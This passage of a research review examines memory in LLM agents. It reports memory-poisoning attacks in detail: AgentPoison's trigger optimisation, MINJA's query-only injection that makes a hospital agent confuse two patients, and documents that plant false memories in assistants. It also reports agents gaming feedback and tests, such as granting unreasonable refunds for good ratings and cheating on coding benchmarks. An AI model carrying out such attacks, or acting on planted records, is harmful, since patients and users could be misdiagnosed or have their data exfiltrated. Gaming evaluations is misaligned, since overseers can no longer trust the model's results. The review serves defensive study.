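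Records can also go out of date when the tasks change. To simulate this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group after another instead of a mixture. With the strict judge, both agents coped well, and Agent-Driver with strict addition alone did better than it did on the mixture. For EHRAgent, deleting records by results alone worked less well than the combined rule, which also deletes unused records. A likely reason is that a record that gave good results on earlier questions keeps its good average after those questions stop coming, so only the combined rule removes it.

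In a further test, EHRAgent's bank could hold only 100 records, its starting size. When a new record pushed the bank over the limit, the agent dropped the record with the worst average results. It still did much better than with the original 100 records, so the gain came from better records and not simply from more of them.

### Who can tell whether a task went well

Outside a benchmark, a program crash or a car collision is still an obvious failure, but a plausible wrong laboratory value is not. Suppose a clinician asks for a patient's latest potassium level and the program reads the wrong admission, returning 4.1 when the right figure is 5.9. Both values occur in real patients, and nothing in the agent's log indicates a failure, so the program goes into the memory bank as a success.

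Wrong values of this kind tend to stay in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into the memory of an agent that answers questions about long conversations with images, and four-fifths of the distorted values were still there at the end of the conversation. Distorted values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the agent cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. The increase was 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer, but only 10 when other records or images did. This is a reason to give a hospital agent access to the original tables instead of having it rely on remembered values.

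Users often can't tell whether an agent's advice was right, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for an answer key. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who reports that caffeine relieves headaches. The agent stores this as a lesson because the user confirmed it on the spot. The report is evidence of immediate relief, but not of what happens to someone who follows the advice every day.

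A language model can also score the run using only what the agent could see, such as error messages and the results of public tests. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate each run from 1 to 5 on whether it finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps were valid, and whether the approach would work elsewhere. The last criterion is meant to catch accidental successes. In the paper's example, a web agent filters a table, edits the first row, and happens to be right. If it stores "edit the first row" as a lesson, it will edit the wrong row when a table is ordered differently.

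MemGuard also keeps each record's score after storage, so doubtful records carry less weight in later searches. It beat ReasoningBank, the store of distilled lessons, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 points on WebArena. A version that used the scores only to decide what to store did worse than the full system every time.

Two groups test a lesson before they trust it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, argue that success on one task does not reliably show that a lesson will help on others. Their agent must write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect, and how to check. They report that 3.6% of the updates that passed testing were harmful. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, replay the decision that a lesson came from,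 with and without the lesson in the prompt. This restores something like the revision step in case-based reasoning.

Replaying a stored experience helps only if the replay shows whether the action worked. A driving simulator can run the same junction again and show whether the car crashes, but rerunning a query on a hospital database will return the same value, such as 4.1, each time without showing whether the query was right.

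### Mistakes that come back through summaries

Agents that store distilled lessons can also introduce errors that were not in the original experience when they write the lesson. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

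So the damage came from repeated rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When the examples were too similar, the lessons fitted only those examples.

Stronger models did not escape this. In another test, an agent had full control over its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

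| Base model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. The paper says they all ended at or below their level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its own. Agents that kept their raw past runs did about as well as most methods that distilled those runs, which is some support for the older design of EHRAgent and Agent-Driver.

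*More Memory, Worse Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, describes how a faulty lesson could return after being deleted. Suppose a hospital agent has stored the rule "count back from today's date", when it should use the database's own clock, and has followed the rule in thirty programs. Someone then deletes the rule, but the thirty programs stay in memory. The next time the agent looks through its past work for patterns, it finds that it always counts back from today's date and writes the rule down again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from error propagation, in which the agent reuses a stored mistake instead of deriving it again from its own behaviour.

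Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, is the design from the previous section that keeps past runs but discards any guidance drawn from them after each task. They compared it with three kinds of lasting memory over ten rounds of learning. The figures are averages over three models and three benchmarks:

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
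| Runs only | 53.5% |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Adding stored lessons to the raw runs made the average worse. In a more direct comparison, the only change was whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it for later. On the household game ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout scored 54.7% when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was only 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on the shopping site.

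That is decent evidence for discarding lessons, but weaker evidence that error reproduction is the reason. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged every lesson whose use coincided with a success rate at least five points lower. In most settings, lessons descended from flagged lessons were flagged more often, in one case by 55 percentage points. But the agents may simply keep retrieving the same lessons for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't report group sizes.

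In another test, they had GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson and permanently added the approved ones to the Anti-Persistence agent. Its success rate on the shopping site fell from 56% to 44%. Since GPT-5.5 had approved these lessons, bad content probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that a general rule is less useful than advice written for the task at hand.

Anti-Persistence does not remove errors from the runs themselves. In the example above, the thirty programs with the wrong date would stay in memory, and the agent could still copy one of them directly.

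In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement in the third turn of a conversation and followed it for twelve more turns, using two small models. When the agent kept rewriting one running summary, the error gradually faded from memory. When it stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed. The choice between them is a trade-off, because rewriting can remove facts as well as mistakes, while raw records preserve both.

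With the running summary, the error faded from the agent's answers much sooner than from its memory. The mistake raised the share of replies containing the error by about 60 percentage points in the first turn after it occurred. By the twelfth turn, the increase was 4 points for one model and 7 for the other, but a direct question could still elicit the error more often than that.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage a few turns later. Restoring a clean memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, restoring a clean conversation removed 28%, and doing both removed 98%. Cleaning the memory alone was not enough because the user's later questions were partly based on the wrong answer.

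### When more memory makes an agent less safe

Accumulated experience can lead to wrong answers, and it can also change which requests an agent refuses. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down strategies as it went. They did not change the model's weights or put anything malicious in its memory. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

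A second problem appeared in agents that learn from customer ratings. A customer-service agent behaved stably for most of 60 simulated rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that the decline can be sudden and can follow a single highly rated mistake.

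To test the effect more widely, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases in which some shortcut had always earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. In a medical example, the past cases rewarded calm reassurance. When a patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across the models, about 72% of decisions were unsafe, compared with none without the memory. This shows how strongly a skewed memory can steer a model, but because the researchers wrote the cases themselves, it doesn't show how often real memories become that skewed.

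A decline in real use is hard to attribute to memory because the tasks can change over time too. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email assistant on the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. Privacy breaches and other violations accumulated over time, but they also did so in an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze copies of the memory at different sizes and asked the assistant the same questions with each copy. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory handled the same question safely.

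Violations still rose as memory grew, and shuffling the order of the stored material made little difference. Some of the questions were chosen because they had caused trouble before, so the absolute rates don't measure how common such violations are in practice.

Some of these failures came from combining records that were harmless on their own. In one example, the assistant had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and it summarised this as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which appeared in no email and which nobody had authorised.

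*The Memory Trap* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to reasonable requests. For example, a user tidying up files asks the agent to stop requesting confirmation. The agent stores this as a general preference, without recording that the request was about tidying files, and later skips confirmation on tasks where a mistake would be serious. More capable models are not necessarily safer in this respect. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than without it.

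The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model that its memories are for reference only and that it has to decide for itself. When Shao and colleagues added this instruction, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe decisions in the tests with skewed cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates improved, but neither came close to its level without memory.

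## Planted records that a trigger brings up

An attacker can also cause mistakes by putting misleading records into an agent's memory bank, which is called memory poisoning. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested this on Agent-Driver, EHRAgent and a ReAct agent that answers general-knowledge questions from a store of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Their attack, AgentPoison, uses a trigger, a short phrase that makes the agent retrieve the planted records whenever a task contains it. Without the phrase, the agent should work as usual.

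The records planted in EHRAgent's memory pair a question with a solution that deletes a patient's data. Those planted in Agent-Driver's memory pair a traffic scene with a sudden stop.

The planted driving records are hard to recognise as malicious. Chen and colleagues took genuine scenes where the recorded decision was to stop and added only the trigger phrase to the description. Anyone reviewing the memory bank would see an odd phrase in each record, but a sensible decision. When the base model receives several of these records as demonstrations, the phrase always appears with a decision to stop, so the model may stop in a new scene that contains the phrase even if the road is clear. For the other two agents, the researchers changed the stored solutions, which a reviewer would be more likely to notice.

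### What the attacker needs

AgentPoison assumes three things, one of which is that the attacker can add a few records to the memory bank. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic when an outside company hosts the memory, or when the agent draws on public sources such as Wikipedia. Neither condition holds for the two main agents as their designers described them. Agent-Driver's records come from a fixed collection of human drives, and EHRAgent writes its own, so an attacker would have to tamper with the collection or break into the store. Later attacks avoid this by getting the agent to write the bad record itself.

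The attacker also needs full access to an encoder, because finding a good trigger involves calculating how a change of wording would move a task's embedding. This encoder can be different from the victim's, since triggers found with one encoder often worked with others, including an OpenAI encoder that outsiders can use only through an online interface.

The third assumption, that the victim's task will contain the trigger, may be the hardest to meet. The triggers are unusual phrases that a clinician is unlikely to type by chance. In a car, perception software produces the scene description, so the attacker would have to get the phrase into that software's output. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, a study of attacks on agent memory and defences against them, points out that the attacker therefore needs access to the input as well as the memory. The attacker could get this access by controlling the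 program that the user types into, for example, or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

An attacker with that much access might have simpler ways to do harm, but the trigger hides the attack. A hospital could test the agent on hundreds of questions and see nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the trigger phrase.

### How the trigger wins the search

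Without a trigger, the agent would retrieve a planted record only for tasks that resemble it, and even then it might retrieve genuine records about the same subject instead. The trigger moves every task that contains it to the same remote region of the embedding space, where there are few genuine records to retrieve.

Chen and colleagues express this with two distances. Let E(q + x) be the embedding of task q with the trigger x added. The attacker takes a sample of tasks, groups the embeddings of ordinary stored tasks into clusters, and calculates

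separation(x) = average of |E(q + x) − c| over all sample tasks q and all cluster centres c

spread(x) = average of |E(q + x) − m(x)| over all sample tasks q

where m(x) is the average embedding of all the sample tasks with the trigger added. The separation is large when triggered tasks are far from ordinary ones. The spread is small when triggered tasks are close to one another, whatever their subject. The attacker looks for a phrase that minimises

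−separation(x) + λ · spread(x)

where λ sets how much the second distance counts. The phrase must also lead the base model to produce the harmful action, and the task must still read fairly naturally with the phrase in it.

The planted records contain the trigger too, so they are in the same remote region. Two-number embeddings are again enough to show the effect. Suppose that a new question about a heparin dose has the embedding (4, 3), and that adding the trigger moves it to (−4, 3). The memory bank holds a genuine record of a similar question at (3, 4) and a planted record at (−3, 4). The cosine similarities are:

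| New question | Genuine record | Planted record |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.96 | 0 |
| With the trigger | 0 | 0.96 |

The agent retrieves the genuine record in the first case and the planted one in the second. The planted record could be about a quite different subject, such as a patient's admissions, because the shared phrase now affects retrieval more than the subject does.

Triggers shift real embeddings less. When Gowda rebuilt the attack, planted records had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with triggered tasks and 0.45 with ordinary ones. Retrieval depends only on which record scores highest, so a gap of that size can be enough for the trigger to bring up a planted record.

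Both distances contribute to the retrieval rate. When Chen and colleagues left out the separation term, the rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent and from 98.9% to 65.6% for the hospital agent. Leaving out the spread term lowered it to 63.0% and 82.0%, respectively. Removing the separation term also lowered the hospital agent's accuracy on questions without the trigger from 72.9% to 65.6%, which might lead someone to investigate.

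### Results on the driving and hospital agents

Chen and colleagues tested the driving agent on 250 scenes and the hospital agent on 100 questions. The results below are for GPT-3.5 with a contrastive retriever, an encoder trained to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

| Measure | Agent-Driver | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: all the retrieved records were planted | 80.0% | 98.9% |
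| Action: the agent chose the harmful action, where retrieval had succeeded | 68.5% | 97.9% |
| End-to-end: the final output had the intended effect | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Normal accuracy with no attack | 91.6% | 73.0% |
| Normal accuracy with planted records in memory | 91.1% | 72.9% |

The retrieval measure is strict because one genuine record among the results might keep the agent from acting on a planted one. Agent-Driver's model chooses from the retrieved scenes, so it can avoid a planted scene only if at least one of them is genuine.

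The attack needed few planted records. The researchers planted 20 among the driving agent's 23,000, and in a separate test a single planted record still gave an average retrieval rate of 62%. Normal accuracy hardly changed in either column of the table, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the attack.

These results show that a handful of planted records can dominate the results of an embedding search and that the base model will often follow them. They are weaker evidence of how much harm would result.

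### Retrieval rates and harm

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80% on each agent. That figure matches the retrieval rate, which averaged 81.2% across three agents, two base models and two kinds of encoder. The action rate averaged 59.4% and the end-to-end rate 62.6%. Even the retrieval rate was not over 80% on each agent, since it averaged only about 64% on the question-answering agent.

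The action rate leaves out every test in which retrieval failed. To find how often the driving agent both retrieved only planted records and chose to stop, one has to multiply the two rates:

0.800 × 0.685 = 0.548

So this happened in about 55% of the driving tests, not 68.5%. For the hospital agent, the product is 0.989 × 0.979, or about 97%, yet only 58.3% of its tests ended with a deletion command in the code. In at least two-fifths of the cases where the agent stated in its reasoning that it would delete the data, it never wrote the command. The 58.3% figure measures commands written, not data lost, and whether such a command could take effect depends on what the database tool permits.

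With Llama 3 as the base model and the same kind of encoder, the order is reversed. The hospital agent retrieved only planted records in every test. It stated the intention to delete, which was supposed to lead to the deletion command, in 21.5% of tests, but wrote the command in 65.6%. The action rate is therefore a poor guide to what the agent finally did. Perhaps Llama 3 often copied the command without first copying the sentence of reasoning.

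The driving agent's end-to-end rate has a different problem. Chen and colleagues counted a test as a success for the attacker if

(1/T) ∫ |p(s) − r(s)|² ds > τ

where p(s) is the car's planned position at time s, r(s) is its position on the reference path, T is three seconds, and τ is a fixed limit. In words, the squared distance between the two paths, averaged over three seconds, had to exceed the limit. This measures deviation, not collisions. If the car brakes hard on an empty road where the reference path continues, the test counts as a success for the attacker even though there is nobody behind to hit it. A sudden stop in fast traffic could of course be deadly, but the measure does not distinguish the two.

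An agent can also stray from the reference path for reasons unrelated to the planted records. GCG, one of the rival methods compared, achieved full retrieval in only 18.5% of driving tests but had an end-to-end rate of 37.8%. More than half of its apparent successes therefore came from scenes where the agent retrieved at least one genuine record. Some of these may be due to a mixture of planted and genuine records, and the rest to ordinary planning errors or confusion caused by a strange phrase in the scene description.

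Separating these causes would require knowing how often the agent strays that far with no planted records, both with and without the phrase in its input. The paper gives no end-to-end rate for the agent under normal conditions. Planted records probably caused much of the 56.8%, since AgentPoison's rate was well above GCG's, but their share is unknown.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which tests a different attack, uses a better measure. It runs each task twice, once with an empty memory and once after the attack, and counts the attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. It does not compare its success rates with AgentPoison's, because the two attacks rely on different assumptions and measures of success.

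### How the tested agents differed from the originals

The abstract also gives the share of planted records as below 0.1%, which is correct for the driving agent (20 in 23,000, or 0.09%) and the question-answering agent (4 in 10,000, or 0.04%), but not for the hospital agent (2 in about 700, or roughly 0.3%). That share is still small, and planting two records is no harder in a small bank than in a large one.

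EHRAgent was designed to retrieve four past questions, but only two records were planted. In 98.9% of tests, all the retrieved records were planted, so the tested version must have retrieved no more than two, or the researchers must have counted retrieval less strictly for this agent. If the original agent retrieved both planted records, it would also see two genuine programs, which might weaken the attack.

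In the hospital test, EHRAgent starts with only four records, and nearly every attack Chen and colleagues tried succeeded against such a small memory bank. They made the test harder by adding 700 records from successful runs. This is a fairer test of an agent that has been working for some time.

For the test, they also changed EHRAgent to rank past questions by embeddings instead of edit distance. A trigger would have only a limited effect on edit distance. Suppose the trigger is 15 characters long. It adds up to 15 edits to the distance between the new question and a genuine past question, which doesn't contain it. It adds none for a planted question that contains it in the same place. If the closest genuine question was 5 edits away before, it is now up to 20 away, so a planted question ranks first only if the rest of its wording is within 20 edits of the new one. Embeddings have no such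 limit, because a short phrase can move a whole sentence's embedding a long way.

Chen and colleagues also changed Agent-Driver's search. The original first search compares only numbers for the car's motion and goal, so adding a trigger phrase to the scene description would not affect it. They instead trained encoders on the driving data to compare scenes as text, so the trigger could affect which records the search retrieved.

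The published rates apply to versions of the two agents that use embedding search, and they don't show that the original versions were equally vulnerable. The experiment is still relevant because embedding search is now the usual choice for agent memory.

### Results with newer models

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are several generations old. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with later models, but only on the question-answering agent. The planted records were meant to make that agent say it did not know the answer, so a successful attack led to a refusal to answer rather than a dangerous act.

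| Base model | Gave the planted answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 37% |

More capable models were sometimes more vulnerable. GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4o-mini but gave the planted answer more than twice as often, possibly because stronger models are better at picking up patterns from demonstrations, including harmful ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never gave the planted answer, but it was right only 37% of the time, so most of its answers were wrong in some other way.

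Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows why such figures need a baseline. In a conversational document-search system, software rewrote the user's last question to include the context before searching. With this rewriting, the system retrieved none of the planted texts. Even so, 29 to 72% of the replies counted as successful attacks, depending on the base model, because the models often generated an "I don't know" reply without the planted texts. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that adding a trigger to a question frequently produced this reply before they had planted anything.

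The results also suggest that a trigger can fail to bring up planted records when a genuine record matches the query closely enough. On real search-engine questions answered from Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. When the researchers added five passages per question that supported the right answer, success fell to 5%. Each added passage began with the question itself, which made it an unusually close match. Still, an agent that handles the same few kinds of task every day will collect many close matches, and these may give it some protection. How much presumably depends on the encoder, since the attack still had an 80% retrieval rate in driving tests with 23,000 stored scenes.

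Gowda reproduced the attack on a memory of 1,000 artificial entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences, with five planted records. At least one planted record was among the five retrieved in every test with the trigger, and in 25% of tests without it. Gowda argues that some earlier reproductions left the trigger out of the task and so underestimated the attack. The 25% rate is also a drawback for the attacker, because a planted record that comes up without its trigger is easier to discover.

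Retrieval rates again overstated the danger, because the models did not always act on the planted records they retrieved. GPT-4o-mini acted on them in 20% of tests when it answered in text and in 48% when it had five tools to call, with an uncertainty range of 34 to 62% for the second figure. GPT-2, a much older model without safety training, acted on them in 90%. The same table lists an end-to-end rate of 68%, but this is a projection from the original papers' results, not a new measurement.

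How an agent stores its memories can matter more than which model it uses. Gowda also tried the attack on Mem0, a widely used memory system in which a language model rewrites each entry before saving it. Retrieval of the planted records fell from 100% to zero because the rewriting changed the wording that the attack depended on. EHRAgent and Agent-Driver store their records largely unchanged, so they would not have this protection.

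Two studies of other attacks cover models from 2026. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several combinations of model and memory system. With the Letta memory system, an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted material in every test but did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of them. With the same memory system, GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved the material in 72% of tests and did what the attacker wanted in 46%. Comparing only retrieval rates would therefore make the GLM agent look less safe than the GPT agent, even though it did what the attacker wanted less often.

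Newer models can still be easy to mislead when a planted memory fits the task. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attacker had no direct access to the memory, yet agents retrieved planted memories in 94 to 98% of closely related tasks. The retrieved memories then influenced the agents' actions in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and 89% with Gemini 3.1. For tasks further from the planted memory's subject, retrieval fell to between 13 and 18%. AgentPoison's trigger was designed to overcome this limit by making unrelated tasks look alike to the search.

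## Records planted through ordinary use

AgentPoison works only if the attacker can write to the memory bank and get a trigger phrase into the victim's task. Later attacks need neither, because an agent that stores its own runs will write the harmful record itself if someone leads it into a harmful run. If the record is about an everyday subject, the agent will retrieve it during ordinary tasks on that subject, without a trigger.

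### A user who makes the agent confuse two patients

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of the agent. The attacker can ask questions and read the answers, but can't edit the memory bank or change other users' questions.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return data on patient B. The attacker needs a stored record that pairs an ordinary question about A with a solution that first states falsely that A's data has moved to B's number, then looks up B. The agent wouldn't normally produce such a solution, so the attacker adds text to the question that makes the false claim and gives a reason for it. The model repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B, and the agent stores the run.

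The added text makes the stored question less like anything a clinician would ask, so the attacker repeats the question with less of that text each time. On each repeat, the agent retrieves records from the earlier rounds, and the model copies the false step from them through experience following, even though the question now contains less of the argument for it. The memory bank ends up with a plain question about patient A whose solution looks up patient B. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent may retrieve that record and look up B instead.

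Dong and colleagues tested the attack on EHRAgent with GPT-4 as the base model. They tried nine patient swaps on MIMIC-III and nine medication swaps on eICU. For each swap, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary questions from other users, then asked 30 new questions about the victim patient or drug.

| Measure | MIMIC-III, patient swaps | eICU, medication swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Attack questions that produced a planted record | 95.6% | 98.5% |
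| Later questions for which the agent made the swap | 57.0% | 90.0% |

Accuracy on questions about other patients and drugs changed by less than one percentage point on average. The second row counts answers whose reasoning contained the swap, whatever the final answer was.

The attack did not weaken when Dong and colleagues moved from GPT-4 to a newer model. On a shopping agent, where the attack tried to redirect requests for one product to another, the swap rate was 77.4% with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o.

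### Shared memory and unfiltered storage

The EHRAgent result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that all users share a memory bank. Dong and colleagues consider this common, since an agent learns more from many people's tasks than from one person's. If every clinician had a separate bank, the attacker's questions would mislead only the attacker. They reply that an attacker could still take over a victim's account, which they think is far easier than gaining direct access to the memory. In a hospital, the attacker would need a staff login whether the banks were shared or separate.

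The other assumption is that EHRAgent stores every run. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, it stored only programs that gave right answers, which would usually exclude a program that looks up the wrong patient. Dong and colleagues left out this check because users of a records agent often can't judge whether an answer is right, which is a realistic assumption for a hospital.

Asking users to approve each run would not necessarily help. The shopping agent stored only runs judged successful, and the attack still worked on it. In the set-up that Dong and colleagues describe, whether the agent stores a run depends on feedback from the person who made the request, so the attacker gives the feedback on an attack question.

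MINJA also takes more effort than AgentPoison, which needed only two planted records in the hospital test. With MINJA, the attacker asked 15 questions, each several times, while everyone else asked 50 in total.

### How correct records compete with planted ones

Ordinary use should dilute the planted records. To test this, Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions while keeping the number of attack questions the same. They used only three swaps on each database. The table gives the share of later questions for which the agent made the swap:

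| Ordinary questions | MIMIC-III, patient swaps | eICU, medication swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% |

The effect fell by more than half on MIMIC-III and barely changed on eICU. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and look alike from one patient to the next, so a genuine question about another patient can outrank a planted one. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the kind of swap, because every MIMIC-III test swapped patients and every eICU test swapped drugs. A drug's name may affect an embedding more than a patient's number does, in which case the agent would keep retrieving the planted records for questions about the drug.

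A handful of correct records made a much bigger difference when Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. With GPT-4o-mini, the swap succeeded in 62% of trials when the memory bank started empty and in 6.67% when it started with six correct records, two of them about the victim patient. With a small Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

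This agent ranked past questions by edit distance, as the original EHRAgent did, and retrieved up to three. Any added text left in a planted question therefore made it a worse match. Retrieving more records brought planted ones back into the results, and with ten, the swap rate for GPT-4o-mini rose to 38%.

Having millions of records doesn't quite support Sunil and colleagues' conclusion that the attack would be very difficult against a working hospital system. The protection probably came mainly from the two correct records about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none, however many records the system holds about other patients.

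### Example files that bring their own memories

An attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent if the agent reads files from outside. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a GPT-4o data-analysis agent through a documentation file of the kind that accompanies software projects. The agent runs code it finds in such files, and this code built a memory store of 110 supposed past successes. A hundred of them described sound practice. The other ten recommended dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping data checks or uploading data to an outside address, and carried labels such as "validated" and "safe".

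Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary tasks. The ten bad records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved (23 of 48 records). The attackers had worded them to resemble common requests. The agent also combined the results of two searches, one for shared words and one for similar embeddings, so a bad record had to rank highly in only one of them.

The paper states that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but its figures cover only retrieval, and retrieval figures often overstated the harm in the AgentPoison tests. The setup also favors the attacker, because someone whose code the agent will run could do damage immediately. The memory store makes the attack persistent, since it stays on disk and can influence later sessions and other users.

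### Correct solutions that don't transfer

Even a correct solution can be harmful if the agent draws too broad a lesson from it. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn their experience into general rules. The attacker, again an ordinary user, submits unusual problems together with correct solutions. Each solution uses a method that works for that problem but fails on most others, and comes with a warning that using any other method would lead to disaster. The agent checks the solution, finds no error, and writes a rule to use the method in general.

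Suppose a hospital has registered one patient twice by mistake. Totaling this patient's doses correctly means adding up both entries. But a rule that combined similar-looking entries for every patient would give wrong totals for nearly everyone else.

Wang and colleagues tested a simple agent running on GPT-4o and the open-source agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4. They used two sets of questions, one of school mathematics problems and one from medical examinations.

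| Agent and subject | No memory | Normal memory | Memory after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, mathematics | 83% | 91% | 40% |
| Simple agent, medicine | 84% | 87% | 43% |
| OpenClaw, mathematics | 96% | 99% | 29% |
| OpenClaw, medicine | 92% | 93% | 69% |

In every row, the attacked agent would have done better with no memory. In a third test, the attack was meant to waste money rather than cause errors. OpenClaw's accuracy at using tools fell only from 100% to 96%, but its steps per task rose from 1.3 to 3.1.

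The solutions were correct, but the attacker had made up the warnings, and removing them cut the attack's success rate on mathematics with GPT-4o from 59% to 15%. So the experiment is weaker evidence about the danger of true experiences than the paper's title implies. More capable models were more susceptible, with GPT-4o-mini at 31% in the same test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models following instructions better and taking more care to avoid the harm described.

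The attack was strongest when the agent drew its rules only from the attacker's cases, and weak when ordinary cases were mixed in. An agent serving a busy hospital would rarely learn from one user's questions alone. EHRAgent and Agent-Driver do not write general rules, so this form of the attack would not work on them.

### Documents that plant memories in assistants

Personal assistants usually keep a separate memory for each user, so an attacker can't plant records through a shared bank as in MINJA. *Hidden in Memory* describes a way to plant them in a private memory through a document. When the user asks the assistant to work on a web page, an email or a report, text the attacker has put there leads the assistant to save a false statement about the user. One such statement is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address. The attacker never sees the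 memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

The researchers combined one reusable attack text with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Some of the memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, while others concerned actions the assistant should take with its tools. When the model itself decided what to save, it saved the false memory at these rates:

| Model | Preferences and beliefs | Actions |
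|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

Claude more often refused openly, while the other models tended to ignore the planted text without comment when they saved nothing. The rates also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5% when a separate memory manager decided what to save, and they also fell when the researchers ran it with documents and memory tools set up in the style of Claude or Gemini.

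A saved memory does harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it. Measured from document to later behaviour, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74% of conversations on a related subject, depending on the model, and in 3 to 66% of related tasks with tools. For unrelated subjects, the rate never exceeded 5%.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. They reused attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, which is how Claude could reach 96% here despite its low rates in the table. The results confirm that the weakness exists in real products, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

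### Which memory designs are more exposed

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, classify attacks by what causes the agent to write to its memory. An agent may save something because a text instructs it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems important. It may also save a summary when a conversation grows too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases that exploit these four channels through material such as web pages, emails and files. They ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same base model in both.

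| Measure | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the attacker's content | 34% | 67% |
| Saved content affected a later session | 17% | 65% |

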